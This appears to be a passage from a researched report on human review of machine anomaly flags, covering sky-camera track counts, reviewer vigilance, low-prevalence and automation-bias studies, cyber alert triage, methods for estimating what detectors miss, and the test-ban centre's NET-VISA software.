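The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might judge that a boat very likely passed cargo but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one blurred image. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

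It sets no minimum probability for an analyst to mark a claim "confirmed", so each unit has to set its own. It also applies to finished analysis, and a message typed to a drone crew has little room for such distinctions.

### From 502,015 tracks to 144

The Galileo Project has published one of the few complete records of anomaly flags and how they were reviewed. It is a civilian project, but its cameras, detector and tracker work much like military ones. *Commissioning an All-Sky Infrared Camera Array for Detection of Airborne Objects* (Domine et al., 2025) covers the first five months of tests, from January to May 2024, at a site in Massachusetts. The version published in the journal *Sensors* kept the main counts from the preprint.

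For this search, the researchers used seven infrared cameras that covered the sky around the site and left out an eighth that pointed straight up. Software detected objects in each frame and joined the detections into tracks. After removing detections near the treeline and tracks with fewer than four points, the researchers had 502,015 tracks.

They then calculated each track's sinuosity, which is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance from start to finish. A straight track scores 1. The software flagged the 81,873 tracks (16% of the total) that scored above 3.

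The researchers call this a "toy" search because they chose a simple measure and an arbitrary threshold to demonstrate their statistical method. Clouds produced most of the flags because they barely move. If a cloud's detected centre wobbles by one pixel in each of 20 frames but ends only four pixels from where it began, the track scores 5. An object that crossed the sky in a straight line at an impossible speed would score 1, so the search would not flag it for review.

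To review the flags, Domine and colleagues made daily summaries showing each track with small images from its start, middle and end. They also examined the original infrared images. Most of the flagged objects were clouds, birds, leaves or aircraft. After this review, 144 tracks (0.18% of the flags) remained unresolved. The researchers think these were probably ordinary objects too.

One reason the reviewers could not resolve them is that a single camera measures direction but not distance. An airliner with a 50-metre wingspan 10 kilometres away appears as wide as a bird with a 1.5-metre wingspan 300 metres away. If the bird flies at 10 metres per second, the airliner would have to fly at 333 metres per second, about the speed of sound, to cross the image as quickly. Without the distance, a reviewer cannot tell a slow bird from a very fast aircraft by movement alone.

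The tracks were also unreliable. The researchers tested the software on simulated videos, for which they knew every true path. They report that it missed about 15% of the paths entirely, but another measure in the paper counts 81% as found, which implies that it missed 19%. About 13% of the tracks it produced matched no real path, and it broke each true path into three pieces on average. If the field data had the same share of spurious tracks, about 65,000 of the 502,015 tracks would correspond to no object.

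Real aircraft were harder to detect. The software detected 3,678 (43%) of the 8,550 that passed within range of a camera while it was recording.

### Why the upper limit was 18,271

Domine and colleagues used the 144 unresolved tracks to calculate a 95% upper limit of 18,271 on the number of outliers that could have passed the cameras. Most of the difference between 144 and 18,271 comes from an assumption about the reviewers.

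The researchers assumed that the share of flags left unresolved could be off by 10 percentage points. They also assumed that the number of flags could be off by 400%, because missing points can change a track's sinuosity considerably. These two assumptions give the uncertainty in the number of unresolved tracks:

81,873 × 0.10 + 0.00176 × 327,492 = 8,763

The reviewers' assumed error contributes 8,187 of the 8,763 uncertainty, or 93%. The researchers then allowed for objects that the software had failed to reconstruct, which changed the estimate from 144 ± 8,763 to 180 ± 10,999. On a bell curve, the 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate, or about 18,270.

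The limit shows how little a count of 144 can rule out when nobody has measured how often the reviewers were wrong, so it is not evidence of thousands of strange objects. With an assumed reviewer error of one percentage point, the same calculation would give a limit of about 3,100. That limit would also apply only to winding tracks, most of which come from clouds and birds.

### Adding distance

The project has since built three sites near Las Vegas that can measure distance by triangulation. If cameras at two sites 10 kilometres apart both record an object 45 degrees above the horizon in the direction of the other site, the object is midway between them and 5 kilometres up. Measurement errors keep the lines of sight from meeting exactly, so the software finds the point closest to all of them, giving more weight to the more accurate cameras.

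*An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues, 2026) tested triangulation on one week of data from May 2026. The calculated distance was within 5% of the correct value in 99% of cases when all three sites detected an aircraft, and in 83% of cases when only two did.

The researchers then examined 365 objects that all three sites had tracked well. They matched 284 to known aircraft. Another 17 had no match but moved like aircraft. The remaining 64 moved at less than 30 metres per second, and the researchers saw from the images that they were small clouds. No object had a typical speed between 30 and 100 metres per second, so speed alone separated the two groups. None of the 365 appeared anomalous.

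Triangulation can also create anomalies. If two cameras look at different objects and their lines of sight happen to cross, the software may place a nonexistent object at the crossing point. Small errors in position also produce large errors in acceleration. Before smoothing, the typical error for aircraft was about 5,100 metres per second squared, or 520 times the acceleration of gravity. Smoothing reduced it to 0.69.

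One of the 365 objects appeared to reach 993 metres per second, nearly three times the speed of sound. A camera had matched it to an aircraft that was 9 kilometres from the calculated track, so Loeb and colleagues discarded it as a mismatch. The distance shows that the label was wrong, but a wrong label alone would not produce such a speed. The software had presumably combined views of different objects.

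The 365 objects were the easiest to check because each had at least 201 position measurements from three sites. The software triangulated 16,278 objects that week, most of them from only two sites. The new sites cannot resolve the 144 tracks from Massachusetts, because nobody recorded the distances at the time.

### Stanislav Petrov's rejected alert

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Ground radar could not confirm or refute the alert for several minutes, until any missiles would have risen above the horizon. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

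He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. By his own account, he thought the odds were about fifty-fifty.

The number of missiles meets this section's definition of evidence because a real first strike would probably have involved more. Suppose a real strike had a 2% chance of showing so few missiles and a malfunction had a 50% chance. Seeing so few would then reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of 25. Petrov's distrust of the system was a good reason to start with lower odds, but it was not a check on this particular alert.

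Petrov therefore did check the alert, but with the odds at fifty-fifty, the accurate verdict was "unresolved". He rejected it partly because of the consequences, since reporting it as a real attack could have led Soviet leaders to launch their own missiles. Being right does not change this assessment, because someone who dismissed every alert without looking would also have been right that night.

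The radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed, which gave Soviet officers independent evidence for the rejection. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

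## Errors people make when reviewing machine flags

An analyst may have to judge hundreds of flags in a shift, nearly all of them false. Attention fades over a long watch, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. They also stop responding to a detector that keeps raising false alarms, and they accept wrong answers from one they trust. Two analysts may reach opposite conclusions about the same flag.

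The armed forces have published very few measurements of these errors among their own analysts. Most of the evidence comes from drone simulations and from studies of laboratory volunteers, radiologists, airport screeners, cadets and cyber-security staff.

### Fading attention on long watches

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why airborne radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Twelve times every half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Over the next hour they got only slightly worse.

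People watching Mackworth's clock for occasional double jumps of its pointer missed more of them in the second half hour than in the first. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The jumps were as frequent and as visible in both half hours, so the cause was the time people had spent watching. Live drone video resembles Mackworth's clock, since long stretches pass without incident and a person may cross a courtyard in two seconds.

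Mackworth's figures are a poor guide to how quickly a flag reviewer's performance declines. Signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas the evidence for a flag stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction, noting that a radiologist can study an image until ready to move on. Drone operators may also have more varied work than Mackworth's watchers did, because people who operate several drones switch between tasks and have software to help them (Wohleber et al., 2019, *Vigilance and Automation*).

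### Missing targets because they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets become rarer, which is called the low-prevalence effect. It can occur even when people aren't tired and the image stays in view. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

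Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although the rarity of targets is probably only one cause.

Part of the explanation is that people stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies show that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. People also demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates this second change from a loss of skill by using two quantities. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone can tell targets from harmless items, and the criterion, c, measures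 how much evidence they require:

share of targets reported = Φ(d′ ÷ 2 − c)

share of harmless items reported = Φ(−d′ ÷ 2 − c)

Suppose an analyst has a sensitivity of 2. With a criterion of 0, the analyst misses 16% of targets and wrongly reports 16% of harmless items. If the criterion rises to 0.5, misses rise to 31% and false reports fall to 7%, although the analyst's eyesight and knowledge have not changed.

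*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large change. Sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. Professionals showed no detectable difference from novices.

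The true average shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported the most extreme shifts, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also had usable data. In most experiments, targets appeared 2–5% of the time. Few experiments tested rates below 1%, where many military searches would fall.

Raising the criterion can be sensible. If 1% of items are targets and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst with a sensitivity of 2 does best with a criterion of 2.3, which minimizes total errors but misses 90% of the targets. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. The low-prevalence effect is an error when people respond to how rare targets are but not to how much a miss matters.

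The rate that matters to a reviewer is the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are real. Suppose one detector catches 75% of real events and half its flags are correct, while a more sensitive one catches 90% but only 1% of its flags are correct. If Wolfe's miss rates applied, reviewers would confirm 70% of real events with the first detector and 63% with the second. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more events can therefore reduce the number that reviewers confirm.

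Laboratory experiments may overstate the problem for analysts who rarely learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people received feedback after every item, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. In some classification experiments without feedback, people shifted the opposite way and began to count weaker examples as targets when clear ones became scarce. An analyst looking for suspicious boats during a quiet month might start to treat ordinary boats as suspicious.

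The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only one remedy increased detection of rare targets: inserting short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

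### Ignored alerts and distrusted silence

An unreliable detector can change a reviewer's compliance, which means acting on an alert when it sounds, and their reliance, which means assuming that all is well when there is no alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* credits this distinction to the researcher Joachim Meyer. False alarms should reduce compliance, while misses should reduce reliance.

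Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Participants flew a series of legs, searching the ground for targets while watching for faults in the aircraft. One group had no aid for finding faults, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were only 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where participants looked, and the results fitted Meyer's distinction.

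In related drone experiments, false alarms and misses by unreliable aids affected different tasks. More false alarms were associated with worse handling of aircraft faults, the task the aid was supposed to help with. More misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, because operators spent their time checking the gauges themselves. Later work by Dixon and colleagues found that the effects overlap, since false alarms also made people less willing to trust the aid when it gave no alarm.

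An analyst whose detector often misses camouflaged vehicles may go back to scanning the raw video, which leaves less time to review the detector's flags. That would be a reasonable response to a poor detector, but it removes much of the benefit of having a detector.

In a 2007 review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon found that people generally performed worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. This was partly because they continued to depend on the aid when they were busy.

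This 70% threshold applies to how often an aid is right overall, not to its precision. It is unclear whether the break-even point is the same for searches in which almost everything is harmless, because a detector that never raised a flag would be right well over 70% of the time.

### Evidence against a "cry wolf" effect

A 2009 study of US air traffic control did not find a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms cause people to ignore true ones. Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision warnings at five control centres, almost half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They could also see the aircraft on radar and had often acted before the warning came.

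Cyber-security is the closest measured parallel to reviewing military flags. Software searches network records for attacks and unusual behaviour, and analysts decide which alerts to escalate. Roden and Layman (2020) note in *Cry Wolf* that often more than 95% of these alerts are false.

In one experiment, 51 people each reviewed 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Such a login may be an attack, but an employee using a private network or a phone that connects through its home country can cause the same alert. Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% were false for the other 26.

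On average, 75% of the first group and 76% of the second judged an alert correctly. These averages do not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because someone in the second group who dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. The share of real attacks caught is a better test, and Layman and Roden (2023) found no significant difference between the groups on that measure.

Reviewers can look worse when a smaller share of flags are real attacks, even if they are just as careful. If both groups judged 75% of real attacks and 75% of false alarms correctly, 75% of the first group's escalations would be real attacks, but only 33% of the second group's would be.

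The experiment was also short, with a median time of 15.6 minutes for all 50 alerts. Participants received written guidance that most or even all of the alerts might be false. Analysts who have closed false flags from the same detector for months may behave differently.

### Accepting the machine's wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on a wrong flag (an error of commission) or to miss an event because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). Automation bias, unlike the low-prevalence effect, depends on what the person believes about the machine.

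The largest military-themed experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

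In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as beginner's overconfidence, in which people learn enough about AI to trust it before they learn its limits.

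But changing an answer is not always an error, and the main measure counts people who corrected a mistake along with those who abandoned a right answer. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, even bad advice, so the experiment is probably better evidence of openness to AI than of harm from it.

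*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the same test to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the visible features, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians did so in 9.0%.

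Those percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was right. Cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for practice-round scores (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made almost no difference to how often civilians changed theirs.

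Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot establish that. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI was far more familiar. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. They put it at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are probably far too high, because they counted advice as followed only if participants changed their answers to match it. Participants who were already right and kept their answers may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

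The number of trials supports this suspicion. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed cases in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets, with five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, would produce about 524 trials with advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. If half the advice was correct, cadets "rejected" it 89% of the time, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice rounds right.

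Neither experiment measured errors of omission, because participants always had an aircraft to identify. For anomaly flags, these errors may be the more serious form of automation bias, since nobody normally looks at items the detector doesn't flag. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Intelligence analysts and fake images

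*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 32 US government intelligence analysts tried to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones without a machine's advice. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session and judged 40 more. Two groups saw the two sets of images in opposite orders, so the researchers could compare verdicts on the same images with and without training.

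Before training, the analysts correctly judged whether images were real or fake 72% of the time, even though they had unlimited time and could zoom in. Training raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points. In several earlier studies, training had helped people spot fakes but also made them more suspicious of real images.

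The images showed people, in portraits and groups, and about half were fake, so the results do not measure how well analysts judge rare objects seen from above. They do show that a single verdict may be weak evidence when a task is difficult. If an analyst is right 72% of the time about both real and false flags, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a flag is real by only 2.6. A flag's chance of being real would rise from 1% to 2.5%.

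### When reviewers disagree

Analysts may disagree because they demand different amounts of evidence or interpret the evidence differently. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, had three security analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company review the same 2,000 alerts in random order. The analysts did not see model scores or the earlier verdicts, which the researchers used as ground truth. By those verdicts, 49.6% of the alerts were threats.

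| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalated alerts that were threats | Threats escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

Analyst A2 would have found more threats by escalating the same number of alerts at random. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

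The average kappa for the three analysts was −0.021, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two people who escalated alerts at random, one at A1's rate and the other at A2's, would still agree on 42% of them, because both would dismiss many of the same alerts.

Different standards of evidence cannot fully explain this result. If A1 and A2 had ranked the alerts in the same order and A2 had demanded more evidence, A1 would have escalated every alert that A2 did. They would then have agreed on 55% of alerts, giving a kappa of 0.22. The analysts must have disagreed about which alerts looked more suspicious, so telling A2 to be less strict would not have solved the problem.

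The figures also do not prove that A1 was the best analyst. The ground truth consisted of earlier verdicts by other analysts at the company, and the alert software's category for each event predicted those verdicts almost perfectly. An analyst who relied on that category would have scored well even if the verdicts were wrong.

Agreement was better on queues that models had selected. On one with 826 alerts, two analysts had a kappa of 0.59 and every alert they escalated was a threat. However, one escalated 6.1% of the alerts and caught only 16% of the threats, while the other escalated 14.3% and caught only 35%. Ghifiardi and Rachman credit the selection for the improvement, but the queues contained different alerts and only four analysts took part in the whole study. That is too few to show how common large disagreements are, though the range from 17% to 62% shows that they can occur.

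Analysts can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a paper on drone teams in virtual reality, warns that a flawed or deceptive AI can lead several operators to make the same mistake. If two analysts both see a box marked "truck" before they look at the image, their verdicts may be as strongly correlated as those of two similar detectors. A second opinion is more useful when the reviewer has not seen the machine's label or the first analyst's verdict.

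### The detections that review removes

Even a good reviewer rejects some correct flags. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) estimated the harm this does by simulating three AI-assisted security detectors, without human participants. The simulation assumed that reviewers confirm 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, and that the system acts automatically on any alert that nobody reviews.

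If P is the detection rate before review, q the share of alerts reviewed and h the share of real attacks that reviewers confirm, the final detection rate is:

D = P × (q × h + 1 − q)

Replacing P and h with the corresponding rates for false alarms gives the final false-alarm rate. The last column of the table uses the same figures, but for a system that drops unreviewed alerts instead of acting on them.

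| Alerts reviewed | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection rate if unreviewed alerts are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 98.4% | 0% |
| 12% | 12.6% | 97.1% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 10.9% | 95.9% | 22.1% |
| All | 0.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Reviewing every alert therefore removes about 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real detections. In the simulation, where 2% of events are attacks, this would remove about 13,300 false alarms and 197 real detections per 100,000 events, and the share of alerts that are correct would rise from 12% to 72%. Ignoring the reviewers' time, reviewing every alert is worthwhile unless missing an attack is more than about 68 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm.

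Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing every alert does not maximise detection, but this is true only when the alternative is to act on alerts without review, as a company might by automatically blocking a suspicious login. Military analysts usually have to confirm a flag before anyone acts on it, so a flag that nobody opens has no effect. In that case, reviewing more flags leads to more detections, as the last column shows.

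The simulation also holds reviewers' accuracy constant regardless of how many alerts they handle or how rare attacks are. The prevalence experiments suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of rare targets. If reviewers missed the same share of real attacks, the detection rate under full review would be 69%.

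## Finding out what the system missed

The detection rate in that simulation could be calculated because the number of attacks was known. A surveillance team doesn't know how many real anomalies its data contains. Its analysts open flagged items, so they can measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. But they seldom look at unflagged items, so they don't know the detector's recall, the share of real anomalies it flags.

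This makes a cautious detector look better than it is. If a team raises the detector's threshold, analysts will see fewer false alarms within days, but they won't learn about the additional events it misses unless smuggled cargo turns up elsewhere and someone traces it back to the boat that carried it.

### Four kinds of miss

In the earlier example of eight trucks at a warehouse, a team could miss the gathering at four different stages.

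| Kind of miss | What happened | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The drone was filming another town | A record from another source |
| Detector | The camera recorded the trucks, but the software raised no flag | A check of unflagged video |
| Review | An analyst opened the flag and wrongly rejected it | A second review of rejected flags |
| Interpretation | An analyst confirmed the trucks but mistook an arms delivery for a market delivery | Later events, or a fresh look at everything known about the site |

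Losses at each stage compound. If sensors record 80% of events, the detector flags 75% of those, reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and analysts understand 90% of the confirmed events, the whole process catches 49% of events. The developer could still truthfully report 75% recall for the detector. Improving the detector to 100% would raise the overall figure only to 65%.

### Auditing unflagged data

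The most direct way to find what a detector missed is to check a random sample of unflagged items. In the earlier example of 1,000 boats, the detector left 922 unflagged, and ten of those had secretly passed cargo. A random check of 100 unflagged boats would have a 32% chance of missing all ten.

Audits become much weaker when events are rare. In waters where 40 boats in 100,000 pass cargo, the same detector would miss ten among about 95,000 unflagged boats, and nine out of ten audits of 1,000 unflagged boats would find none of them. After such an audit, the navy could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged boats were misses, which could still be 285 boats. The detector caught 30 boats, so its recall could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

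Auditors are more likely to find what the system missed if they check more of the items that scored just below the threshold. If they check half of these items and find three smugglers, they should estimate that the whole group contains six. But a smuggler who keeps the transponder on and follows a normal route will score far below the threshold, and only a very large random sample is likely to include that boat.

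Auditing rejected flags takes less work than auditing cases the detector never flagged. The analyst in the boat example rejected 45 flags, three of which marked real events. A second reviewer would find about six times as many real events per check among these rejected flags as among the boats that were never flagged.

Auditors also miss real events. Real events are even rarer among unflagged items than among flags, so the low-prevalence effect is likely to be strong. If planted examples show that auditors recognise only 70% of real events, the team should divide the number the auditors find by 0.7.

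### Planted events and independent records

A team can also plant events and count how many the system finds, as the Galileo Project did with its simulated videos. If a detector finds 75 of 100 planted convoys, its recall for convoys of that kind is probably between 65% and 83%. The team can test the analysts separately by planting ready-made flags in the review queue. In a working military system, someone must remove the planted items before they reach a report or a drone crew.

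The result applies only to events like the planted ones. Planners tend to plant the tactics they have thought of, and developers may have trained the detector on those same tactics.

Comparing the system's flags with an independent record avoids this problem because the events are real. The Galileo Project used transponder data to measure how many real aircraft its software detected. However, transponder data exclude aircraft that fly with the transponder off, which are the ones an air force most wants to find. Other records may not be independent of the detector. For example, a list of smugglers whom police have caught is not independent if the police used the detector's flags to catch them.

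### Estimating misses from overlap

Analysts can use two detectors that search the same data to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose analysts confirm 80 events from detector A and 60 from detector B, with 40 on both lists. Together, the detectors have found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different events.

Detector B found 40 of A's 80 events, or half. If B also finds half of all events, its 60 are half the total:

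total = 80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120

The detectors therefore missed about 20 events. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 105 to 134.

The method assumes that B is no better at finding A's events than at finding the rest. But both detectors will probably find large trucks on open roads and miss small ones under trees. The overlap then makes B look better than it is, so the estimated total is too low.

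For example, suppose there were really 200 events, and one detector found 80 of them and the other found 60. If the detectors were independent, they would have 24 events in common on average. With a correlation of 0.36, they would have 40 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 120. That total implies that the detectors missed 20 events, when they would actually have missed 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the same counts would fit a total of about 440. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 between image classifiers, so the estimate of 120 is best treated as a minimum.

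More data from detectors A and B would not show which total is right. A third detector with a different kind of sensor can help, because engineers can check whether A and B overlap more than expected among the events it detects. Events that none of the three can detect still do not affect the counts.

Other errors make the estimate too high instead. If software fails to match ten of the 40 shared events, the formula gives 160. The estimate is also too high when the detectors specialise, such as when a radar mostly finds metal boats and a camera mostly finds wooden ones.

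### HAYSTAC's planted movements

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded some of the movement models described earlier, built its HAYSTAC programme around planted events. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) explains that researchers lacked movement data with ground truth, so nobody could measure what a detector missed. Some teams insert activity into a simulated city and others try to find it. Because the organisers know which movements were inserted, they can identify any that the searching teams miss.

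IARPA's HAYSTAC programme aims to identify 80% of anomalous activity, according to a summary revised in June 2025. Its teams are also meant to generate normal activity that is only 10% detectable. Independent testers measure both detections and false alarms.

*Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) reports on a government-run trial in which the organisers placed 113 of the research team's trajectories among two months of simulated movements. Nine detectors, each built by a government contractor, searched for them in four simulated settings. In most combinations of detector and setting, the detector found less than 40% of the trajectories, a result that met the standard the government had set for the research team.

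That is less than half the programme's 80% goal, but the trial was deliberately hard because the planting team was trying to avoid detection. The trial was also small: if the trajectories were divided evenly, each setting had about 28, and a detector that found 11 of them could have a true detection rate from 24% to 58%.

In other ways, the trial may have been too easy. Some contractors had built both a detector and one of the simulations, and Bavikadi and colleagues thought this gave their detectors an advantage. Many detectors were also better at flagging odd points within a trajectory than at identifying the person. The researchers suspect that an artefact in the planted data caused this. If so, the detectors might not flag points as well in real movements. The researchers do not report false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many harmless people an analyst would have had to review.

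Rahman and colleagues had better results in their Tokyo simulation, where an independent team planted anomalies using rules that it kept secret. The perfect score mentioned earlier came from a version in which anomalies were common. In a larger version, only 0.57% of people had an anomaly, and the model had less detailed location data. Its average precision was 78% for identifying these people, but 20% for identifying the five-minute periods when something unusual happened. Those periods were so rare that 20% is far better than chance, but an analyst might still have to search much of a person's 120-day record. The model had trained on labelled examples, so the tactics were not new to it even though the rules were secret.

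### The test-ban centre's corrected lists

The International Data Centre in Vienna has more than 20 years of data on both false alarms and misses. It monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, using stations around the world that record vibrations in the ground and sound in the oceans and air. Software detects signals at each station, groups those that seem to come from the same event, and produces its final automatic list about six hours later. Analysts then reject false events, correct real ones and search for real events the software missed. Most of the real events are earthquakes.

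Graham and Le Bras's *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* reports that from 2000 to 2020, analysts rejected about 43% of automatic events, and the events they added made up about 20% of their reviewed list. For every 100 automatic events, they therefore kept about 57 and added about 14.

The centre also produces a stricter list, which requires signals at three primary stations and a minimum quality score. By that standard, analysts rejected about 50% of automatic events and added about 17% of the events on the final list. Some of the rejected events were real but had been recorded by too few stations, so the rejection rate overstates the false alarm rate.

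*Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) explains that the software may combine real signals from different sources into an event that never happened. Analysts can often recognize a false event from the stations that recorded nothing. The automatic grouping ignores those stations, according to *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026). If a working station nearby would record an event of this kind 90% of the time, the lack of a signal there reduces the odds that the event is real by a factor of about ten.

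### An earthquake that eight stations recorded

Later figures suggest that the software missed more than the 20-year average. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, counted 167,966 events that analysts added between January 2010 and November 2022, or about 36 a day. These made up 27% of the broader reviewed list. The researchers identified added events by database number, which stays the same when an analyst corrects an automatic event. When they compared the events' details instead, the share rose to 36%, but this method probably counts some heavily corrected events as new.

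Most of the added events were small, and half had signals from fewer than four stations. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh similarly found that the great majority were below magnitude 4.

The software sometimes misses larger events too. Wang and colleagues examined a magnitude 4.4 event in the South American region that eight seismic stations had recorded. The first automatic list included it, but the two later lists did not, so an analyst had to add it by hand.

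The problem was how the software labelled the signals. An earthquake produces several types of wave, which travel at different speeds and by different routes. To decide whether signals came from the same event, the software needs to know each signal's wave type. For this event, it identified the type correctly at one station at most. At one of the stations, it had correctly labelled only 130 of 1,913 waves (7%) of one common type from nearby earthquakes.

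This was a detector miss. The software detected the signals at every station but lost the event when it grouped them, so a lower detection threshold would not have fixed it. Wrong labels are common. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues report that analysts relabelled about a third of the 2023 detections studied.

### What NET-VISA changed

NET-VISA, which the centre's analysts have used since January 2018, instead groups signals by searching for the set of events that best explains all of them, allowing for the chance that a station missed a real event or recorded a false signal. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reported that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older software.

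Results from regular operations were similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019, the older software missed 30% of the events on the strict reviewed list, while NET-VISA missed 14%. The share of false alarms hardly changed, as 53% of NET-VISA's events were not on the strict list, compared with 56% of the older software's.

The final list improved much less. Analysts still begin with the older software's events and then review the extra ones from NET-VISA. In the 1,200 days after they began doing this, their broader list contained 4.6% more events than in the previous 1,200 days, or about seven more a day. The gain was small because analysts were already finding many of the missing events by hand. A new detector's effect on a team's recall therefore depends on what the team was already catching.

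In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues test newer versions of NET-VISA with a score that penalises a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one. In their test, NET-VISA found 77–78% of the events on the broader list.

### What the analysts missed

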